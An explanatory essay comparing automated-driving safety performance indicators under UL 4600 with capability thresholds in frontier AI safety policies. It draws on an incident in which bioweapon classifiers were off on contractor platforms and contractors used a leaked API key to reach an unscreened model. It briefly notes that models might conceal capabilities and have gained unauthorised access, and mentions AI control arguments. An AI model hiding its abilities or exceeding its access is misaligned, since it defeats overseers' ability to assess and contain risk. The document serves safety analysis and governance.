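# Automated driving safety indicators as a template for frontier AI risk indicators

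## Safety indicators in automated driving and capability thresholds in frontier AI

In both automated driving and frontier AI, companies release machine-learning systems before anyone can list all the ways those systems might fail. Both fields have methods for acting on warning signs. A company that runs driverless vehicles measures, for example, how often a camera misses a pedestrian, compares the figure with a limit it set beforehand, and reviews its argument that the vehicle is safe if the figure exceeds the limit. A company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models tests them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that passes a stated level. The driving method is more developed, and its main written source is UL 4600, a 2020 standard.

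### Indicators, claims and safety cases

An indicator is a quantity measured because it bears on safety, such as the share of pedestrians that one of a driverless taxi's cameras fails to detect. A threshold is the value beyond which that quantity is no longer acceptable. Choosing it requires knowledge of the whole vehicle. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of what it should see, which may or may not be good enough depending on what the other sensors detect. A threshold can also apply to a whole fleet, as in the paper's example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres.

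Missed detections are a leading indicator, a measurement that should warn of harm before it happens. Collisions on public roads are a lagging indicator, a count or rate of harm that has already happened. Collision counts are hard to dispute, but when collisions are rare, the counts accumulate very slowly. If a fleet with that budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres has an incident in its first year, it may be the one the budget allows or the start of a trend, and it takes a longer record to determine which. Missed detections can be counted from the first day of testing, but someone has to check whether they predict collisions.

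A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument is made up of claims, which are statements that must be true for it to hold. For example, UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes UL 4600, divides pedestrian avoidance into two claims, that the vehicle steers around the pedestrians it detects and that it stops if it cannot steer around them. Both depend on a further claim, that the vehicle's sensors and software detect pedestrians well enough. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), UL 4600 calls for manufacturers to support such a claim with at least two figures, the rate of missed objects and the rate of ghost objects, which are things the system reports that are not there. The camera's 1% enters the argument in this way.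 UL 4600 uses the term safety performance indicator (SPI) for a measured quantity that has both a threshold and a claim attached.

Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) connect the method's rise with a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following design rules was enough to make a system safe. They also report that good safety cases are hard to write and review, so a bad one can give false comfort, and that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although practitioners mostly think it does.

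### UL 4600

Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit that develops safety standards, published UL 4600 on April 1, 2020. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the 281-page document as the car industry's first dedicated standard for fully autonomous vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the safety firm Edge Case Research, was a principal contributor. According to his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the committee that voted on it included vehicle developers and suppliers, consumer advocates, assessors, academics, and state and federal officials, with members from North America, Europe and Asia. The third edition, from March 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition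 of UL 4600* (2023).

The standard is voluntary. Koopman explains that even a manufacturer that adopts it can use its own employees as assessors, provided they are independent, and need not show its safety case to anyone outside the company. National governments can go further, and UL Standards & Engagement has reported that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard.

An assessor applying UL 4600 judges the quality of the argument that the vehicle is safe. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, according to a UL Standards & Engagement press release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means and must defend their choice. The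 standard includes long lists of prompts to get them to consider awkward situations they might otherwise leave out.

That much freedom would be hard to justify if nobody checked again after launch. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) provide that check. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes them as mandatory under UL 4600, which requires a company to keep monitoring whether its safety case still holds and to act when an indicator violates its threshold. The standard's definition includes both leading and lagging indicators. Lagging indicators would hardly be enough on their own, because the company needs a safety case before it carries its first passenger, when the collision count is still zero and therefore uninformative.

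### Capability thresholds and frontier safety frameworks

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. The harms that most concern people who work on their safety are much larger than a traffic collision. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" for damage such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Lagging indicators are poorly suited to harm on this scale because they measure it only after it has happened.

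Developers therefore track what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two thresholds for each type of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that the most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

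A capability threshold matters only if crossing it triggers a response, which is usually set out in an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea early on, describes it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, with a delay if they are not ready. Capability X might be the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

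Developers publish these promises in a frontier safety framework, a company policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a safety case to argue that a model stays below every threshold in its framework. The developer would also have to show why staying below those thresholds keeps the risk acceptable, which frameworks tend to leave implicit.

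METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed by mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By METR's count of December 2025, twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies also keep revising their policies. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's, five of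 them numbered 3.0 or higher.

Setting capability thresholds began as a voluntary practice and is becoming a legal duty for the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026.

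The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual audits by independent third parties, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, though this requirement does not take effect until January 2028. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

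It is uncertain how much any of this constrains developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify what they say. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that five leading companies have fuller frameworks than before, but that these still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

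### Why anyone compares the two

Engineers train driving systems and language models on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so neither comes with a complete list of the ways it can go wrong. UL 4600's safety performance indicators (SPIs) suit that situation. Koopman and Kane describe an SPI as a guard against omissions and wrong assumptions in a safety case, and an AI developer would benefit from such a guard at least as much as a carmaker would.

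Both fields also have to act before they have much data on harm, and this is harder for frontier AI. Stelling and colleagues observe that traditional high-risk industries improved their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI developers can rely on doing the same. Some harms could be global or irreversible, and capabilities may arrive before the safeguards for them exist. A model might conceal what it can do, and competition may reward speed over care. A robotaxi company can study collisions and check whether its leading indicators predicted them. There is no such record for pandemics started with a model's help. Cyber harm falls somewhere in between, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

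Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, are among the researchers who apply safety engineering to frontier AI. Their background is in safety assurance, the discipline of judging how much confidence an argument for a system's safety deserves. Their main complaint about AI safety cases is that they mostly defend the release of a finished model on the ground that tests turned up nothing dangerous, whereas a safety engineer expects the argument to start with the first design decisions and continue until the system retires. They point out that aircraft are safe because of how engineers build them, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

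Under ISO 26262, an international automotive safety standard, car manufacturers work to safety integrity levels, which specify how much risk reduction a hazard requires. Feakins and colleagues at York see a potential analogue in the levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to decide on safeguards. They add that integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, while the AI levels grew out of voluntary commitments, and that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

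SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their work, grades AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include measurable proxies for the size of a risk (key risk indicators) and for how well a safeguard works (key control indicators). Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural at this stage of the industry. However, a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that overly demanding criteria don't fully explain the low scores. The grades cover only what companies have put on paper, which may differ from what they do.

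The frontier AI sources make little use of driving. Buhl and colleagues name autonomous vehicles among the industries that already use safety cases, the York paper refers to driving in its passage on integrity levels, and SaferAI draws mainly on aviation, nuclear power and finance. The pairing of UL 4600's indicators with capability thresholds is therefore largely an inference from two separate literatures. Both literatures do draw on British defence sources, since UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and Buhl and colleagues cite the UK Ministry of Defence for theirs. UL 4600 and California's law also both let the company decide how much danger is too much.

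The similarity between driving safety indicators and capability thresholds is not enough to make one a template for the other. UL 4600 ties each indicator to a claim in a safety argument, but it is unclear what claim a capability threshold in a company policy relates to. It is also not obvious how to set the threshold's value, since neither the standard nor the Californian statute supplies one. Other open questions are whether the indicator predicts harm, how anyone would find out if the harm has never happened, what the company must do once a model crosses the threshold, and who checks that the company chose the right things to measure.

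## Tying an indicator to a claim in a safety case

As of 2021, UL 4600 described a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a performance metric specifically related to safety, which allowed almost any measurement to count as an SPI. That year, Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane proposed a stricter definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. They defined an SPI as a metric that is "supported by evidence" and compared with a threshold to "condition a claim" in the safety case. In 2024, Ratiu and colleagues quoted this as the standard's own definition, so a later edition seems to have adopted it.

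### The parts of the definition

A metric is a measurable value. It can describe how the vehicle performs, how well a team designed it, or whether staff follow procedures. Koopman and Kane's examples are maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs and serious defects per thousand lines of code. Aviation uses the term safety performance indicator (SPI) more narrowly, for metrics about operations and safety management. Under the broader definition, a company can have SPIs long before its vehicle carries anyone.

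"Supported by evidence" means that the values come from measurement, such as a count of the pedestrians a camera missed, and not from a calculation predicting that it would miss 1% of pedestrians.

The comparison with the threshold must normally give a result of true or false, but the rule can be as complex as the engineers like. For example, it might check whether a combination of speed, distance and road surface falls inside the region they consider safe. Koopman and Kane call a result of "false" an SPI violation.

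The last part is the claim. Conditioning a claim means making it depend on the comparison, so that if the result is false, the claim must be revised or removed from the argument.

Koopman and Kane give ride smoothness as an example of a measurement that fails this test. Passengers like gentle cornering, so a company may well measure smoothness and set a target for it. Smoothness is then a key performance indicator (KPI), a measure of how well a product does its job. It is not an SPI, because rougher cornering doesn't make any claim in the safety case false. Rough cornering might be a symptom of sloppy control that also causes crashes, but it might not. To make smoothness an SPI, a company that suspected a link would have to add a claim about the quality of the vehicle's control to the safety case, find evidence that roughness bears on that claim, and set a limit.

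Under UL 4600, anything related to safety belongs in the safety case, so a measurement with no place in the safety case's argument is by definition unrelated to safety. This makes it hard for a company to keep presenting such a measurement as a sign of safety without extending the argument to include it.

An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which stops a vehicle when something goes wrong. An SPI violation means that the safety argument has a flaw. Some violations may also trigger a shutdown, but many others require no action by any one vehicle, and some become visible only when engineers look back over data from the whole fleet.

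### What a violation proves

The engineer who creates an SPI asserts that if the claim is true, the metric will be on the right side of its threshold. It follows that the claim is false if the metric is on the wrong side, but nothing follows about the claim if the metric is on the right side. Ratiu and colleagues call an SPI an under-specified estimate of the claim's negation, meaning that it detects some of the ways the claim can fail and misses others.

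Koopman and Kane say that an SPI within its threshold supports its claim, but support is much weaker than proof. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) uses evidence, which a company mostly gathers before an assessment, to support a claim, and SPIs to detect situations in which the claim might be false. "Might" is arguably right for many real indicators, because a measured rate can exceed its threshold by chance in a small sample, and engineers can set a threshold more strictly than the claim needs. Exceeding the threshold proves the claim false only when the claim itself contains the threshold, as in "the camera misses no more than 1% of pedestrians".

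An example with invented figures shows how the levels fit together. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city. Its top claim, adapted from Wagner and Carlan's template, is that the automated driver is safe enough for the streets and conditions in which it operates. That claim depends on the claim that the taxi avoids pedestrians, which depends on the claim that its sensors detect them. The taxi has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The engineers consider the risk acceptable if both sensors miss the same pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 encounters. They reason that if each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

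The lowest claim is therefore that the camera misses no more than 1% of pedestrians. To measure this, people review the recordings and calculate the share of the pedestrians they find that the camera missed. In November the figure rises to 3%, perhaps because of dark evenings and dark coats. This is a violation, and the claim about the camera is false. With the lidar still at 1%, the engineers' calculation now gives three missed pedestrians in 10,000 instead of one, so the claim about the sensors fails too.

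The taxis may not have hit anyone. Ratiu and colleagues point out that low-level claims fail more often than high-level ones and with milder consequences, because other safety mechanisms and margins usually stop a fault from becoming an accident. But the company can no longer explain why the taxis are safe enough, so it needs to fix the camera or find a better argument.

Now suppose that each sensor misses 0.8% of pedestrians, well within its limit, but that every miss happens in heavy rain at night, when the two fail together. Both sensors then miss the same 80 pedestrians in every 10,000, which is eighty times the acceptable rate, but neither SPI registers a violation. The engineers wrongly assumed that the misses were unrelated, and they had not attached an indicator to that assumption. A count of pedestrians missed by both sensors would have shown that the assumption was false. Ratiu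 and colleagues accept that such gaps will occur, because a safety case is too large for engineers to attach an SPI to every claim. An auditor can separately test whether a given set of SPIs is sufficient.

Leading and lagging indicators tend to be attached to claims at different levels of the argument. Wagner and Carlan attach lagging SPIs, such as crashes and near hits, to claims near the top, and leading SPIs, such as rates of sensor malfunction, to claims further down. They require every SPI to be within its threshold when the vehicle enters service. They concede that meeting the thresholds means little on the first day, when there is hardly any data, and they rely on monitoring afterwards to build confidence.

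### What chapter 16 requires

Chapter 16 of UL 4600 turns the definition into duties for the company. Ratiu and colleagues list nine clauses:

- Clause 16.1.1 requires the company to include SPIs in its safety case.
- Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 cover how the company defines them. A note under 16.2.2 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.
- Clause 16.3.1 covers the collection of SPI violations and metric data.
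- Clause 16.3.2 covers the use of SPI data to improve the vehicle.
- Clause 16.3.3 covers the use of other data to check how well the SPIs predict trouble, and to improve them.

Chapter 9 of the standard requires the company to record which system configuration produced each piece of SPI data. Without that record, the engineers in the taxi example could not tell whether the 3% came from the old camera software or the new. Chapter 14 requires a company planning a software update to consider whether its SPIs need updating too. Both requirements would suit AI developers, who replace their models every few months.

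### Policy rules in frontier AI

A capability threshold resembles an SPI in that a developer measures something and compares it with a limit, but the threshold is usually not tied to a claim in a safety case. An example is CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The company responded with classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls on exemptions from those classifiers, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and security against theft of the model.

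Crossing CB-1 triggered a rule that a model with this ability needs these safeguards, but it did not necessarily falsify any claim. If Anthropic had argued that Mythos Preview was safe because it could not help a novice build a weapon, the same test result would have falsified that claim, and the threshold would have worked like an SPI's threshold. But once a developer relies on safeguards, its case for safety depends on whether they work, which a capability test cannot show.

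A threshold is also easier to move when it isn't tied to a claim. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a model used to meet Anthropic's second threshold, for novel weapons, if it could "significantly help" threat actors, but it must now be able to "functionally substitute" for hard-to-find experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route to a weapon.

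The new wording may be better, but a company can change a policy rule by publishing a new version of the policy, without having to change anything else. If the threshold were a condition of a claim in a safety case, the company would also have to show that the claim above it still followed from the looser limit.

### Safety cases for frontier AI and their critics

A safety case would supply the missing claims. Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024 but acknowledged that it was largely unclear what one would look like. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies frontier models, have since drafted sketches. One sketch is an argument that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Another concerns AI control, which means safeguards intended to work even if the model tries to get around them.

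Capability thresholds would fit naturally into an inability argument, because a high enough test score falsifies the claim that the model lacks the ability. A control argument needs indicators that measure the safeguards instead.

Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers at York, find that such drafts often omit the reasoning that should connect a claim to its evidence. In the cyber sketch, no argument connects the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" to the evidence placed directly beneath it. Safety engineers expect an explanation of why that evidence is enough. Anyone adding an SPI would need the same explanation, because it determines which test score would make the claim false.

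The York researchers' main complaint is that AI safety cases justify a finished model and neglect the rest of its life cycle. This complaint applies to an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues, on which the Institute's sketches build. The framework covers a "deployment window" and concentrates on the decision to deploy, though Clymer and colleagues say it could be adapted to decisions about training. The York researchers think decisions about training and deployment belong in the same safety case. For example, a developer might alter the training data so that the model learns less about weapons, or managers might weigh the risks of a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case in the engineering tradition would include a record of those decisions, made at the time, as evidence.

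Feakins and colleagues raise a similar objection to how Hilton and colleagues divide the work into components such as a "pretraining safety case". Hilton and colleagues also imply that arguments from a company's organisation and training culture suit only systems with low capability. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the opposite may be true, since the more capable a system is, the more it needs a careful organisation around it.

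The criticism is fair about emphasis, but the omission is only partial. Feakins and colleagues note that AI safety cases provide for monitoring after release, and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. For SPIs, the period after release matters most. If a developer treats its argument as finished on launch day, there is no current claim for later measurements to falsify, and a bad result may not lead anyone to reconsider the release decision.

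According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases because he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm the reasoning of the people who use them. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. For example, a team assigned to argue for safety could start looking for support and stop looking for problems.

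The York researchers reply that safety engineers have debated Greenblatt's worry for years, and use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. On this view, making a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. The reply works as a defence of well-made safety cases, but it does not establish that companies in a commercial race would produce them.

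SPIs offer a more specific defence against biased reasoning than the York reply does. An engineer who attaches an SPI to a claim has to say beforehand what observation would prove the claim wrong, which makes that observation harder to explain away later. This protects only the claims that have an indicator, and the company chooses which ones do.

### The gap in Anthropic's classifier coverage

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on the dangers from its models under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The second report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a failure involving blocking classifiers that a simple SPI could have caught. These classifiers are programs that screen conversations with a model and are meant to stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

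Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web, from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms contractors use to give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic says that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled people its CB-1 threshold concerns.

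The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off the logging as well as the blocking, so the traffic never reached any of Anthropic's review processes.

Anthropic's capability threshold could not have revealed this. The company had concluded that its models needed classifiers and had built them, so the threshold appeared to have worked. But the assumption that the classifiers were running was wrong, and no capability test checks it.

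In a safety case modelled on UL 4600, that assumption would be a claim. The top claim might be that Anthropic's models do not give serious help to anyone building a biological weapon. It would depend on the claim that the classifiers stop dangerous conversations, which would require that they recognise such conversations and run on all traffic that has no approved exemption. An SPI for the last of these could be the number of exchanges screened divided by the number that should have been, with a threshold of, say, 99.9% for each platform. On the contractor platforms the result would have been zero, which would have been a violation from the first day's count in May 2025, eleven months before the gap closed.

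That result depends on which traffic the engineers count. Averaging over all of Anthropic's traffic could hide the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the models handled 100 billion exchanges in those months. The 133 million unscreened ones would be 0.13% of the total, so coverage would be 99.87%, which meets a company-wide threshold of 99%.

The count of exchanges that should have been screened also has to come from a source the flag could not affect. An engineer who took it from the safety logs would have calculated full coverage, because the unscreened exchanges were missing from those logs. Treating all flagged traffic as exempt would have hidden the problem too, so the engineer would need a separate list of approved exemptions. The servers' request count might have served as the total. The raw transcripts certainly existed, since Anthropic later searched them.

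Anthropic now says that its first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A team that overlooked the same platforms would have left them off its list and measured coverage only on the others. A count taken at the servers would have included the contractor traffic even if no one had thought of it. Koopman and Kane present SPIs as protection against oversights in a safety case, but here that protection would have required data from outside the team's list.

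A second incident on the same platforms supports counting at the servers. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was exposed this way for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the incident in April 2026 from an outside tip. The traffic would have passed through the servers even though nobody would have put an illicit route on a list of platforms to monitor.

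A coverage violation would have falsified the claim that the classifiers were running, without showing that anyone had received help with a weapon. Anthropic found little sign that anyone had. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5's ability to pick out the dangerous conversations, since staff read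 only 92 transcripts.

By the same one-way logic, full coverage would not have proved that the models were safe, because a classifier can screen every conversation and still miss the dangerous ones. The claim that the classifiers catch dangerous conversations needs a separate indicator, such as the share of red-teaming attempts that get past them.

Anthropic eventually revised its February rating of the risk from very low to low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places this change in the category of non-novel chemical and biological weapons and links it to the eleven-month gap. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, by the same step. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes that separate change to recent cybersecurity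 incidents.

UL 4600 would require reopening a verdict when one of its supports turns out to be false. Anthropic did so six months after publishing the verdict, and it warns of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Finding those issues with SPIs would require explicit claims about each safeguard. Anthropic has made its claims more explicit for misalignment than for weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes the report's treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formalised, so someone would first have to write down many of the claims that the indicators are meant to test.

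## Setting the threshold

UL 4600 requires a company to give every safety performance indicator (SPI) a threshold but supplies no values. The company has to derive each one from the amount of risk it considers acceptable. In driving, that amount is often a rate. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, for example, gives a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres.

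### From a risk budget to a limit

A collision budget can be converted into a limit on sensor misses, as the invented driverless taxis with a camera and a lidar illustrate. Suppose each taxi has to avoid a pedestrian once every 100 kilometres, which makes a million encounters in 100 million kilometres of driving. If both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, that happens 100 times. To stay within a budget of one collision, 99 of those 100 misses must end harmlessly, because a sensor detects the pedestrian a moment later or the pedestrian steps back. If the engineers can only justify assuming that 90 will, they need to tighten the limit on joint misses to one in 100,000 encounters.

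Engineers can also use the budget as a threshold for the collisions themselves, if they allow for chance. If the fleet has driven 50 million kilometres, a fleet exactly on budget would have had 0.5 incidents on average. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k incidents when m are expected is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. For m = 0.5, the chance of at least one incident is 39%, so one incident is no reason to give up the claim that the fleet is within its budget. The chance of at least two is 9%, and of at least three 1.4%, so a third incident within that distance would come close to falsifying the claim.

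A limit of three incidents rarely gives a false alarm, but it also misses most fleets that are too dangerous. A fleet with three times the budgeted rate would average 1.5 incidents in 50 million kilometres and has only a 19% chance of reaching three. Lowering the limit to two would catch it 44% of the time, but would also give a false alarm for 9% of on-budget fleets. More driving improves both figures. After 500 million kilometres, a limit of 11 incidents gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time and catches the dangerous fleet 88% of the time.

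The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of indicators. If a company tracks 50 independent indicators, each with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is just over 50%.

### What a clean record proves

Before launch, a company would like to show a record with no incidents. Suppose its vehicles make n trips, each with the same chance p of an incident. The chance of no incidents is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this expression equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. The company can then claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

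The same bound applies to distance. If the fleet has driven its 50 million kilometres without an incident, the company can only claim a rate below six incidents per 100 million kilometres, six times the budget. It would need 300 million kilometres without an incident to show that it meets the budget.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths in 2016. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

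These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. If a company replaces the driving software after 100 million miles, it can't add later miles to the earlier ones unless it can argue that the change didn't affect safety.

### Karnofsky's tripwire

A frontier AI developer has no such rate to start from, because the catastrophes it wants to prevent haven't happened. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky instead starts from an ability, which he calls a tripwire capability. His example is a model's ability to guide someone through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

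The person he has in mind has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give this person a "substantial chance" of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

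Nobody can run the direct test, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they can build a weapon. Karnofsky describes increasingly indirect substitutes. Volunteers could attempt equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless organism, or human experts could play the part of a future model while researchers record where novices need help. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it would be one.

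*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, because easier tests become uninformative as models improve. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test is left that could show that the model is safe, and the developer should act as though the tripwire may have been crossed.

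A developer that waits for clear proof of a dangerous ability will probably act too late, so the primer recommends a buffer. The "then" part of the commitment takes effect when tests suggest the model is getting close to that ability. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the danger point. A model just under the trigger at one test could therefore grow at most fourfold before the next, and would still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger point.

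That margin depends on ability growing predictably with training. According to the primer, a model may also show new abilities when someone prompts it differently or gives it more tools, and neither adds to its training compute.

Karnofsky chose his tripwires by looking for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and by drawing on conversations with companies, government institutes and subject experts. He calls this process nowhere near sufficient, and says that AI companies had published their own tripwires without explaining how they arrived at them. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

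Even a precise tripwire does not determine how much risk is acceptable. A 10% chance of success per attempt could lead to no disasters or a hundred, depending on how many people try and how many of them the safeguards stop.

### Risk tolerance, KRIs and KCIs

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer must not exceed, ideally expressed as a probability and severity of harm per year. To stay within it, the developer sets one threshold for a key risk indicator (KRI), such as a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks, and another for a key control indicator (KCI), such as the success rate of its safeguards. Once the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach its own. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third.

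Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to build a weapon with a model's help, that 1% of them would succeed without safeguards, and that the tolerance is 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. Ten people a year would succeed without safeguards, so the safeguards may let through only one attempt in 100. The KCI threshold is therefore 99% of attempts stopped.

If the best available safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, the developer can still meet the tolerance by limiting itself to models with which 0.1% of attempts would succeed. If it releases the 1% model with the 90% safeguards, it has accepted one success a year, even if it never wrote that figure down. Campos and colleagues think developers generally set their tolerance implicitly, through their choice of safeguards, which makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to determine. They expect developers to adjust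 capability rather than safeguards in practice, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. They say a developer that can't reach the required KCI threshold must pause development.

The calculation also depends on the number of attempts, which the developer does not control. If a helpful model attracts 5,000 people instead of 1,000, the safeguards have to stop 99.8% of attempts. This is presumably why the scheme includes external KRIs, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models.

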